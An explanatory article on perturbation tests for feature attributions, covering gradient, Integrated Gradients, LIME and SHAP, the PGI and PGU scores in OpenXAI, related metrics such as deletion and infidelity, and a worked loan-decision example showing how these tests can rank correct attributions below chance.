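# Testing feature attributions by perturbing the top-ranked features: how the test works and where it misleads

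## Feature attributions and the question of faithfulness

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it mattered to that prediction. People use attributions to explain models in medicine, finance, law and science. The many methods for computing attributions often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to tell a good attribution from a bad one. A common kind of test, called a perturbation test, changes the features that an attribution ranks highest, usually by adding random noise, and measures how much the model's output changes. If those features drove the prediction, the output should change a lot.

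### One loan decision, several explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model. The model is a function. Facts about an applicant go in, and out comes a number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability that the applicant will repay. Each fact is a feature, and the number is the prediction probability. Real models of this sort are often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can read off what they do. An invented model with three features is small enough to write down:

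probability = 0.40 + 0.10 × min(income, 5) − 0.02 × debt − 0.15 × missed payments

Income is in tens of thousands of euros a year and debt in thousands of euros. Because of the "min", income above 50,000 euros adds nothing to the output. An applicant earns 60,000, owes 10,000 and missed one payment last year. The model's output is 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.55. The bank requires 0.60, so it refuses the loan.

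An attribution for this decision is a vector of three scores, one per feature. Five well-known methods fill in the vector as follows.

The gradient method scores each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature at the applicant's current values. The applicant's income is above the cap, so a slightly higher or lower income doesn't change the output, and income scores 0. Debt scores −0.02 and missed payments score −0.15.

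Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Debt now scores −0.02 × 10 = −0.20, so it ranks ahead of the missed payment. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), Simonyan and colleagues introduced the plain gradient method for neural networks, and Shrikumar and colleagues introduced gradient times input.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a baseline, which is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

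scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of zeros, income rises from 0 to 6. The slope is 0.10 for the first five-sixths of the path and 0 after that, so income's score is 6 × 5/6 × 0.10 = 0.50. The three scores add up to 0.15, which equals the difference between the applicant's 0.55 and the baseline's 0.40. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

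*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and colleagues, 2016) introduced LIME, which samples artificial inputs in the neighbourhood of the real one, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, and they depend on how wide the neighbourhood is. If the sampled incomes spread around 60,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, about 31 per cent fall below the cap and income gets a coefficient of about 0.03. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the coefficient is roughly 0, as with the gradient.

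*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how each one changes the prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Suppose the bank's applicants average 40,000 euros of income (after the cap), 8,000 euros of debt and 0.2 missed payments. The average prediction is then 0.61. The applicant's prediction is 0.06 lower, and SHAP divides this difference among the features.

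| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Order by absolute score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | −0.02 | −0.15 | missed payment, debt, income |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −0.20 | −0.15 | debt, missed payment, income |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.15 | income, debt, missed payment |
| LIME, wide neighbourhood | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.15 | missed payment, income, debt |
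| SHAP | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.12 | missed payment, income, debt |

Every row is calculated correctly for the same model and applicant, yet each of the three features ranks first in at least one row and last in another.

Most of the difference comes from what the methods measure. The gradient measures local sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes as a feature moves slightly from its present value. Integrated Gradients and SHAP measure contribution, which is how much of the prediction is due to a feature having its present value instead of a baseline value. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction and classes gradient times input as a measure of contribution. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) explains that an image classifier's gradients show which changes would make a picture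 look more or less like a car to the classifier, which differs from showing what in the picture is evidence for a car. In the loan case, the output has no local sensitivity to income, but income makes a large contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable version of this case to argue that plain gradients are defective as attributions. That seems too strong if someone wants to know which small change would alter the decision, but it is fair if they want to know what produced it.

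Smaller choices, such as the units and the baseline, also affect the scores. If debt were measured in tens of thousands of euros, its slope would be −0.2 and it would top the gradient ranking, so slopes are only comparable once the features share a scale. Raising the baseline income from zero to 40,000 lowers income's Integrated Gradients score from 0.50 to 0.10. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual baselines as zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, and special references such as a blurred image, and none of these is right for every purpose. Two methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zeros and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally, and they concede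 that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

Attribution methods also disagree on real models. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four methods on a neural network's prediction that one patient had diabetes. SHAP scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence for diabetes. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84 per cent said they meet conflicting explanations in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that, in the same study, the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

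### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most rows of the table would sound reasonable to the refused applicant as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents the model, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, describe a medical version, in which a model bases its diagnoses on the hospital's name or the patient's postcode. An explanation that lists fever and heart rate instead would reassure doctors when they ought to distrust the model.

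Asking people to rate explanations is therefore a poor check on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if the raters understood the model well enough to judge, nobody would need the explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by whether explanations help people perform better at a task. They give the counterexample of an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

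Comparing an attribution with the regions a human would point to has the same weakness. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) considers a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier outputs "car" largely because of the road, a faithful attribution marks the road, but a score based on a human-drawn box around the car penalises it for doing so.

There is some evidence that, in practice, a method can do better than another on one of these two properties and worse on the other. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. It compared LIME with attention, the weights that a network itself assigns to words. In the paper's tables, attention matched the human markings better than LIME on five of the seven datasets. On all seven, though, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's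 confidence more than deleting those that attention ranked highest. This second measurement is itself a perturbation test, so the result supports the distinction only as far as one trusts such tests.

### Why there is usually no answer key

The direct way to check faithfulness would be to compare an attribution with the correct one, but for most models nobody knows the correct one. A person can label a photograph "car" and grade a classifier against that label, but no comparable label exists for how much a network with millions of parameters relied on each pixel or each line of a loan application.

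Some models are simple enough to provide an answer key for attributions. For a logistic regression, which weights the features and adds them up, Dai and colleagues count how many of an attribution's top k features are also among the k features with the largest weights. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) uses decision trees, where the path to each output can be traced. Even a linear model has more than one possible key. In the loan formula, the key for debt could be the weight, −0.02, or the weight times the amount owed, −0.20. Rawal and colleagues object to using the weights because they are the same for every applicant, while an attribution is supposed to explain one applicant's result.

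Artificial data doesn't solve the problem either, because the researcher decides which features determine the correct labels, not which features the model uses. In *OpenXAI*, an open-source benchmark for attribution methods, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) describe labels that depend on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model can reach high accuracy from C and D alone. An attribution that correctly names C and D would then be marked wrong if the benchmark lists A and B as the right answer.

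Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical checks because, in every one they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad score came from the altered data, a badly behaved model or a bad attribution. They argued instead from axioms such as completeness. Axioms rule out some methods, but several methods satisfy reasonable sets of them, so a user with two conflicting explanations of a refused loan still has to choose between them. Perturbation tests offer a way to choose. They need only the model, an input and the attribution, and they score the attribution by how the output changes when the input is perturbed.

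Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the idea assumes some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Contributions are often not independent. If a bank lends whenever at least one of two guarantors is solvent, and both are, removing either one changes nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that neither mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg also regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable, since any summary of a model loses information. They ask instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is, and a perturbation test does at least produce a graded score.

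### From flipped pixels to noise in tables

Bach and colleagues (2015) first used the test on handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, they introduced a method that divides a network's output score among the pixels by passing it backwards through the layers. To check the method, they flipped pixels from black to white or the reverse, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The network's confidence in the correct digit fell quickly, whereas it fell much more slowly when they started with pixels that scored near zero. Some of the most important pixels were blank, such as those on the empty left side of a 3, which became an 8 when they were filled in.

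Samek and colleagues applied this test to photographs in the same year. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square, and after 100 steps had altered 15.7 per cent of the picture. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve, is the drop in the model's output averaged over all the steps and all the images. They compared each ranking's score with that of a random order of squares, and on one of three image collections, gradient-based rankings did worse than the random order. They thought this was partly because the pictures differed from those the network had trained on.

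Petsiuk and colleagues turned the procedure into a pair of scores in 2018. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, and a faster fall in the predicted class's probability gives a better score. Insertion starts from a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, and a faster rise gives a better score. DeYoung and colleagues defined two similar scores for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain.

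For tables of numbers, Dai and colleagues used noise instead of deletion. They added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every feature outside the top k, repeated this many times and averaged the absolute change in the predicted probability. If the attribution is faithful, the change should be small, because the features outside the top k should not matter. OpenXAI includes this measure, which it calls PGU, and a counterpart called PGI, which adds noise to the top k features instead. Agarwal and colleagues applied both to six attribution methods on seven real datasets, several of them about credit.

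Altering an input may make it off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the score might drop for that reason alone. Petsiuk and colleagues found that if the pixels restored to a plain grey canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. The problem also affects tabular data, where many features are categories. For example, a form might ask whether the applicant rents, owns a home or lives with family. Models usually receive the answer by one-hot encoding, as three columns of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0. In the German Credit dataset in OpenXAI, this encoding turns 20 features into 60 columns. Adding Gaussian noise to the housing columns can produce values such as 0.8 for renting, 0.3 for owning and −0.1 for living with family, which no real applicant could have.

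## How the perturbation test is run

For tabular data, the test needs a trained model f, an input x with d numerical features, and an attribution for the model's output at x. If the model is a classifier, f(x) is the probability it gives to one class. The test then goes as follows:

1. Compute the attribution, which gives d scores.
2. Rank the features by the absolute size of their scores, so that −0.15 ranks above +0.10.
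3. Choose a number k. The k highest-ranked features form the top-k set, Sₖ.
4. For each feature in the top-k set, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independently of the other features, and add it to the feature's value.
5. Leave all the other features as they are.
6. Run the model on the altered input x′ and record |f(x) − f(x′)|, the absolute change in the output.
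7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new random numbers, perhaps 100 times, and average the changes.
8. Do the same for other values of k and average the results.
9. Do the same for many test inputs and average again.

### PGI and PGU

Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, call the quantity in step 7 the prediction gap and define it for any set of features S:

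PG(x, S) = E[ |f(x′) − f(x)| ], where x′ is x plus noise on the features in S

E stands for the expected value, which is the average over infinitely many draws. A finite number of draws only approximates it, although for tree models a squared version has an exact solution. The two scores in OpenXAI are prediction gaps for different sets:

PGI(x, k) = PG(x, Sₖ)

PGU(x, k) = PG(x, all features outside Sₖ)

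A higher PGI and a lower PGU are better.

The test takes the absolute value of each change because the noise goes up as often as down. Gajewski and colleagues point out that without it, large positive and negative changes could cancel, giving an important feature a score near zero. In a linear model they would cancel exactly, whatever the feature's weight.

Both scores depend on k, and there is usually no obvious value to pick. Agarwal and colleagues therefore plot the score against k and report the area under the curve. Gajewski and colleagues write this as a plain average:

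PGI(x) = (1/d) × [ PG(x, S₁) + PG(x, S₂) + … + PG(x, S_d) ]

The top-ranked feature is in all d of these sets, the second in all but one, and the last only in the final set. A mistake at the top of the ranking therefore affects more of the terms than a mistake near the bottom. The attribution scores affect PGI only through the ranking, so two attributions with the same ranking always get the same PGI.

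When k = d, the top-k set contains every feature, so every attribution, even a random one, gets the same PGI. The PGU is always 0, since no features are left to perturb. These terms can't change which attribution scores best, but the PGI term at k = d is often the largest in the average and makes the relative differences between methods look smaller.

### The settings in OpenXAI

A single noise scale σ is comparable across features only if the features share a scale. In the appendix to a revised version of the OpenXAI paper, Agarwal and colleagues report using min-max scaling, which maps a feature's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1, and setting σ = 0.1. A typical piece of noise is therefore about a tenth of the feature's range. They draw 100 perturbations and run the benchmark on the first 1,000 test inputs of each dataset. With 23 features, scoring one attribution method by PGI at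 every value of k would take 2.3 million model queries.

Min-max scaling is sensitive to extreme values. If incomes in the data run from zero to a million euros, then σ = 0.1 stands for 100,000 euros, more than most applicants earn. Gajewski and colleagues instead subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that the same noise is comparably large for every feature.

Agarwal and colleagues flip discrete features at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. They set the flip probability to σ√(2/π), which is the average absolute value of a draw from a zero-mean normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A 0/1 column therefore changes by the same amount on average as a continuous feature, about 0.08 when σ = 0.1. But flipping the columns of a one-hot encoding separately may not make sense.

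The software library defaults to σ = 0.05 and a flip probability of 0.03, which differ from the paper's values. The formula would give a flip probability of about 0.04 for σ = 0.05. Anyone who runs the library with these defaults is running a different test from the one in the paper.

Some settings of the attribution methods also affect the results. LIME samples its artificial inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same noise scale the test uses. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, uses that scale too. OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients omits the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, so it returns average slopes instead of contributions. For a logistic regression, those slopes are proportional to the model's weights, so the method ranks features in the same order as the plain gradient. The two methods have identical PGI and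 PGU scores in the paper's logistic regression results.

OpenXAI includes a random ranking as a control. A PGI value is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the model, the data and σ. For a logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, the random ranking gets a PGI of 0.039. SHAP gets 0.045, which is only slightly better than chance by this measure, and the gradient gets 0.076.

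The appendix describes the average as covering all values of k, but the published numbers seem to come from a shorter range. The benchmark also records the share of an attribution's top-k features that are in the correct top-k set, averaged over k in the same way. For a random ranking of HELOC's 23 features, the expected share is k/23, which averages about 0.52 over every k. The published figure is 0.149, close to the average for k = 1 to 6, roughly the top quarter of the features. The figure for the Adult Income dataset, which has 13 features, fits k = 1 to 4. The random ranking's PGU on HELOC, 0.098, is also far above its PGI, as expected if k stays small, because most features are then outside the top-k set. Over the full range, a random ranking's PGI would be larger than its PGU. A replication that uses every k is therefore unlikely to match the published scores.

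### From attribution to score in the loan example

The loan model from earlier is small enough to follow through the whole test. Suppose incomes in the bank's data range from 0 to 100,000 euros, debts from 0 to 20,000 euros, and missed payments from 0 to 4. After min-max scaling, the applicant's values are 0.6 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.25 for missed payments, and the model becomes

f = 0.40 + min(income, 0.5) − 0.4 × debt − 0.6 × missed payments

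The output is still 0.55. The gradient scores are 0 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.6 for missed payments, so the ranking is missed payments, debt, income.

With k = 1 and σ = 0.1, the test adds noise only to missed payments. If the first draw is −0.12, the feature's value falls to 0.13 and the output rises to 0.622, a change of 0.072. If the second draw is +0.05, the output falls to 0.52, a change of 0.030. The average absolute change over these two draws is 0.051. With more draws, it approaches 0.6 × 0.0798 = 0.0479.

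For k = 2, the test adds noise to debt as well, and the prediction gap rises to 0.0575. This is less than the sum of the gaps for each feature alone because the changes sometimes offset each other. For k = 3, the test also adds noise to income. This changes the prediction only if it takes income below the cap at 0.5, which happens in about 16 per cent of draws, so the gap rises only to 0.0609. The average of the three gaps, 0.0554, is the gradient's PGI for this applicant.

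The table gives the same calculation for three other rankings from the earlier example. The random control is the average over all six possible orders. The last two columns are averages over k = 1 to 3.

| Ranking | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 2 | Gap at k = 3 | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient: missed payments, debt, income | 0.0479 | 0.0575 | 0.0609 | 0.0554 | 0.0150 |
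| SHAP: missed payments, income, debt | 0.0479 | 0.0517 | 0.0609 | 0.0535 | 0.0229 |
| Gradient times input: debt, missed payments, income | 0.0319 | 0.0575 | 0.0609 | 0.0501 | 0.0200 |
| Random order | 0.0294 | 0.0487 | 0.0609 | 0.0463 | 0.0260 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros: income, debt, missed payments | 0.0083 | 0.0367 | 0.0609 | 0.0353 | 0.0351 |

Integrated Gradients does worse than the random order on both scores, although its attribution of 0.50 to income is correct relative to a baseline of zeros. Noise barely affects its top-ranked feature.

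PGI and PGU also rank different methods second. SHAP does better than gradient times input on PGI because it ranks the feature with the largest single gap first. It does worse on PGU because it ranks debt last, and noise on debt changes the output more than noise on income. The two scores use different sets of features, so one can't replace the other.

### How deletion, comprehensiveness and infidelity differ

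An online catalogue from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists dozens of papers with other tests that change features according to an attribution and measure the effect. The tests differ in whether they change a fixed number of features or proceed step by step, and in whether they start with the most or the least relevant features. Some measure a relative difference, the loss in accuracy or a statistical distance instead of the difference in the output.

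Deletion, the score from Petsiuk and colleagues for images, is the area under the curve of the model's output as pixels disappear:

Deletion = area under f(x with the top-k pixels set to 0), as k goes from no pixels to all of them

*Supplementary material for "RISE"* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the algorithm, which blacks out the pixels in batches of N until the image is entirely black and plots the probabilities against the fraction of steps completed. A smaller area under the curve is better.

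In the same notation, the two scores from DeYoung and colleagues for text are:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without Sₖ)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(Sₖ alone)

Here f is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so the pair resembles PGI and PGU. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average number of words that people marked as evidence in the dataset. They also average each metric over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, and compare the results with those for random scores, averaged over ten runs. On a dataset of film reviews, comprehensiveness is 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, it is −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random scores, so the attention ranking has no measurable advantage over chance.

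Infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It treats the attribution φ as a set of predictions about the model:

Infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

The vector I contains the amount to subtract from each feature. The term I·φ multiplies each amount by the feature's score and adds up the results, which gives the change in the model's output that the attribution predicts. The rest of the formula is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

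| Test | What happens to the chosen features | Does the direction of the change count? | Scores or ranks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGI and PGU | They get noise around their present values | No | Ranks |
| Deletion | They take a constant value | Yes | Ranks |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | They disappear from the text | Yes | Ranks |
| Infidelity | They move by an amount the user chooses | Yes | Scores |

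The choice of replacement partly depends on the kind of data. A text model accepts a shorter sentence, but a model for tables usually needs a number in every column, so the old value has to be replaced. For images, Petsiuk and colleagues considered blurring the pixels instead of setting them to a constant, but rejected this for deletion because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Gaussian noise with a small σ leaves even more of the original information in place, since the new value is usually close to the old one. Deletion and comprehensiveness thus measure the effect of removing a feature, while PGI measures the effect of changing its value slightly.

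The direction of the change matters when a feature counts against the prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, wrote eight tests in a common notation and found that comprehensiveness and its relatives reward only falls in the original score, whereas PGI rewards any change. If removing a feature in the loan example means setting it to zero, removing the missed payment raises the probability of repayment from 0.55 to 0.70, so its comprehensiveness is −0.15. DeYoung and colleagues consider a negative value counter-intuitive if the removed words were the reason for the prediction. Removing income lowers the probability to 0.05, which gives +0.50. At k = 1, the Integrated Gradients ranking therefore scores higher than the gradient ranking on comprehensiveness, while the gradient ranking scores higher on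 PGI. If a test counts direction, it makes more sense to rank features by their signed scores, with evidence for the prediction at the top, than by absolute size.

Infidelity is the only one of these tests that checks the scores themselves. The result depends heavily on the choice of the perturbation I. Yeh and colleagues list several options: the full difference between the input and a baseline, that difference for a subset of the features, or the difference from a baseline with added noise. They prove that different choices make different attributions optimal. If I changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best attribution is the gradient. If I removes random groups of features with a particular weighting, the best attribution, once multiplied by the input, is the Shapley value.

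Suppose the perturbation I sets one of the loan model's three features to zero, each with equal probability, with the features in their original units. Infidelity requires scores per unit of the feature, so the Integrated Gradients score for income becomes 0.50/6. Integrated Gradients then predicts the change correctly for all three features, and its infidelity is 0. The gradient is right about debt and missed payments but predicts no change for income, where the true change is 0.50, so its infidelity is 0.50²/3 = 0.083. Integrated Gradients therefore does better than the gradient on infidelity, although it has the worst PGI in the table above and the gradient has the best. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing slopes and contributions separately.

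Doubling all the Integrated Gradients scores would leave the method's PGI unchanged but raise its infidelity from 0 to 0.104, which is worse than the gradient's. The DFKI catalogue describes several related but less strict tests that set groups of features to zero, add up each group's attribution scores, and correlate these sums with the changes in the output. Doubling every score doesn't affect the correlation, but changing the proportions between the scores can, even when the ranking stays the same.

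## What the score measures in theory

For simple models, the prediction gap has a one-line formula. The formula shows which attributions get a high PGI and how a correct attribution can still get a low one.

### What a positive gap proves

If a model ignores every feature in a set S, then f(x′) = f(x) whatever noise the test adds to those features, so the prediction gap is exactly 0. A gap above 0 therefore proves that the model depends on at least one feature in S, somewhere in the region that the noise reaches. This holds for any model and any noise, even though part of the region may consist of inputs that no real applicant could have. The gap doesn't identify which feature in S is responsible.

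A gap of 0 does not prove that the model ignores a feature. The test averages a limited number of random draws, and the model may respond only to changes larger than any of those drawn. The test also holds all the other features at their current values. If a bank's model uses missed payments only when an applicant has no guarantor, adding noise to missed payments won't change the output for an applicant who has one. The gap of 0 is correct for that applicant, but the model still uses missed payments for applicants without a guarantor.

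In most models, nearly every feature has some effect on the output, so this logic rarely shows which of two attributions is better. Comparing attributions with PGI therefore means comparing the sizes of prediction gaps, and a linear model shows what determines those sizes.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

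If the test adds noise εⱼ to every feature j in S, the output changes by the sum of wⱼεⱼ over those features. Each εⱼ has variance σ², so each term has variance σ²wⱼ². The draws are independent and normal, so their sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance σ²Σwⱼ². The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Hence

PG(x, S) = σ × √(2/π) × √(Σ wⱼ²), with the sum over the features in S

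For every k, the gap is largest when S contains the k features with the largest absolute weights, so ranking the features by |w| gives the highest possible PGI. It also leaves the smallest weights outside the top-k set, which gives the lowest possible PGU. The slopes of a linear model are its weights, so the gradient method always produces this ranking.

The input x doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so every applicant has the same gaps and the same best ranking. For a linear model, then, PGI amounts to scoring attributions against the model's weights. Rawal and colleagues reject the weights as a standard for judging attributions, yet they credit PGI with adapting to the individual input.

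Logistic regression passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so for small σ the gap is p(1 − p) times the linear formula. This factor is the same for all features, so it doesn't affect which ranking is best. Ranking by |w| is in fact best at any σ, because the curve always rises. The factor does affect how much each applicant counts in an average over many applicants. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so a borderline case counts about five times as much as a near-certain one. The gradient scores better than SHAP in OpenXAI's logistic regression results for HELOC, which fits this derivation.

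### Local sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a linear model has weights 2, 1 and 0.5, and an applicant lies 0.05, 0.6 and 0.4 above the mean on the three features. If the features are independent, SHAP's score for each feature is its weight times the applicant's distance from the mean. The noise scale is 0.1.

| Feature | Weight (gradient) | Distance from mean | SHAP score | Gap when noise is added | Change when the mean replaces the value |
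| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.20 |

The gradient ranks the features 1, 2, 3, while SHAP ranks them 2, 3, 1. The PGI averaged over k = 1 to 3 is 0.174 for the gradient's order and 0.117 for SHAP's. The average over all six possible orders is 0.140, so SHAP does worse than chance even though its attributions are exact. SHAP is meant to divide up the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Feature 1 has the steepest slope, but it accounts for little of that difference because this applicant is almost average on it.

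Replacing features by their means reverses the result. Noise on feature 1 moves the output twice as far as noise on feature 2, but replacing feature 2 moves it six times as far as replacing feature 1. Averaged over k, SHAP's order scores 0.77, the gradient's 0.57 and a random order 0.60. On this test, the gradient's order does worse than chance, even though its attributions are also exact.

Both tests multiply the weight by a step. With noise, the typical step is the same for every feature because the tester sets it through σ. With replacement, the step is the applicant's distance from the mean. A sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains, whereas a contribution is in units of output. Converting a sensitivity into a change in output requires choosing a step, and PGI and SHAP use different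 ones.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call the two quantities local and global attribution. Their example is a model of an investor's capital in ten years, which is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The slopes show that an extra euro would earn more in the second investment. If the investor holds 200,000 euros of the first and 5,000 of the second, however, the first supplies 210,000 euros of the final capital and the second only 50,000. A test that adds the same noise to both would rank the second investment first, whatever the investor holds.

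The two rankings agree if the applicant is equally far from the mean on every feature. They also tend to agree across a population. If all the features are standardised and have similarly shaped distributions, the average absolute SHAP score in a linear model is proportional to |w|. The conflict is therefore about individual applicants, and averaging PGI over many of them doesn't remove it, because the test scores each applicant's ranking before it averages.

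Real models show the same reversal. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and explained its predictions for 100 test inputs. When they added Gaussian noise to the chosen features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. When they set the features to zero, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. They report consistent results for other models and for HELOC. LIME is in the second group because their version sets features to zero. A version that samples Gaussian noise, like OpenXAI's, should behave more like the gradient.

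Gajewski and colleagues ranked features in tree models by repeatedly adding whichever feature most increased the squared prediction gap, then compared this ranking with SHAP's. The top features usually differed, and the difference was clearer with smaller noise. All this fits the linear derivation, in which PGI with Gaussian noise measures local sensitivity rather than contribution relative to a baseline.

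### Thresholds, curves and interactions

The gradient describes how the model's output responds to an infinitely small change in a feature, while noise changes the feature by a finite amount. This difference doesn't matter in a linear model, but in other models it can help or harm the test.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and the applicant's x₁ is above the threshold by four standard deviations of the noise. The output depends entirely on x₁, but only about 0.003 per cent of draws cross the threshold, so the gap is 0.00003. With 100 draws, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that none crosses and the measured gap is exactly 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. If the model also gave a second feature a tiny weight, PGI would rank that feature first.

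Rawal and colleagues give an example of this. Their data form four clusters centred on (±2, ±2), and the model uses only whether x₁ is above 0. For an input at (2, 2), PGI gives nearly the same score to the correct explanation, which names x₁, and to one that names x₂, unless the noise is wide. At σ = 0.5 the threshold is four standard deviations away. At σ = 2 about 16 per cent of draws cross it, but many of the noisy points then lie outside the clusters. Rawal and colleagues argue that choosing a good σ would require knowing the right explanation in advance. That is too strong for this example, because noise on x₂ never changes the output, so a tester who tried several values of σ would eventually see the difference.

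With curved functions, changing σ can reverse the ranking. Take f = x₁² + 0.3x₂ at the point (0, 0). The gradient is 0 for x₁, because x₁² is flat at its minimum, and 0.3 for x₂. Noise on x₁ changes the output by ε², which averages σ², while noise on x₂ changes it by 0.3|ε|, which averages 0.24σ. At σ = 0.1 the average changes are 0.010 and 0.024, so x₂ ranks first, as it does for the gradient. At σ = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.12, so x₁ ranks first. SHAP would also put x₁ first if both features were standardised and independent. The average of x₁² would then be 1, so x₁ = 0 would put the output 1 below its average, while x₂ would contribute nothing.

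The finite step is an advantage here because it detects a dependence that the gradient misses. The same is true at a sharp corner. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of |x₁ + x₂| near the points where the sum is 0, with a third feature that has no effect. LIME gave that third feature a substantial share of the importance. A straight line fits a V shape badly, and the best fit around the corner is flat. But adding Gaussian noise to x₁ or x₂ at the corner gives a gap of about 0.8σ, and adding it to the third feature gives 0.

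Interactions between features cause a different problem. If f = x₁x₂ and both features are 0, noise on either one alone changes nothing, because the other still multiplies it by 0. At k = 1, PGI and PGU are therefore both 0, whichever feature is ranked first. A PGU of 0 would normally mean that the attribution has left out nothing important, but noise on both features gives a gap of 2σ²/π, or 0.0064 at σ = 0.1.

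Averaging over k partly fixes this. If a third feature has a weight of 0.01 and a gap of 0.0008 on its own, it scores higher than either interacting feature at k = 1, so a tester who reports only k = 1 would prefer the attribution that ranks it first. Averaged over k = 1 to 3, however, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ scores 0.0043 and the order x₃, x₁, x₂ scores 0.0027, so the attribution that ranks the interacting pair first does better.

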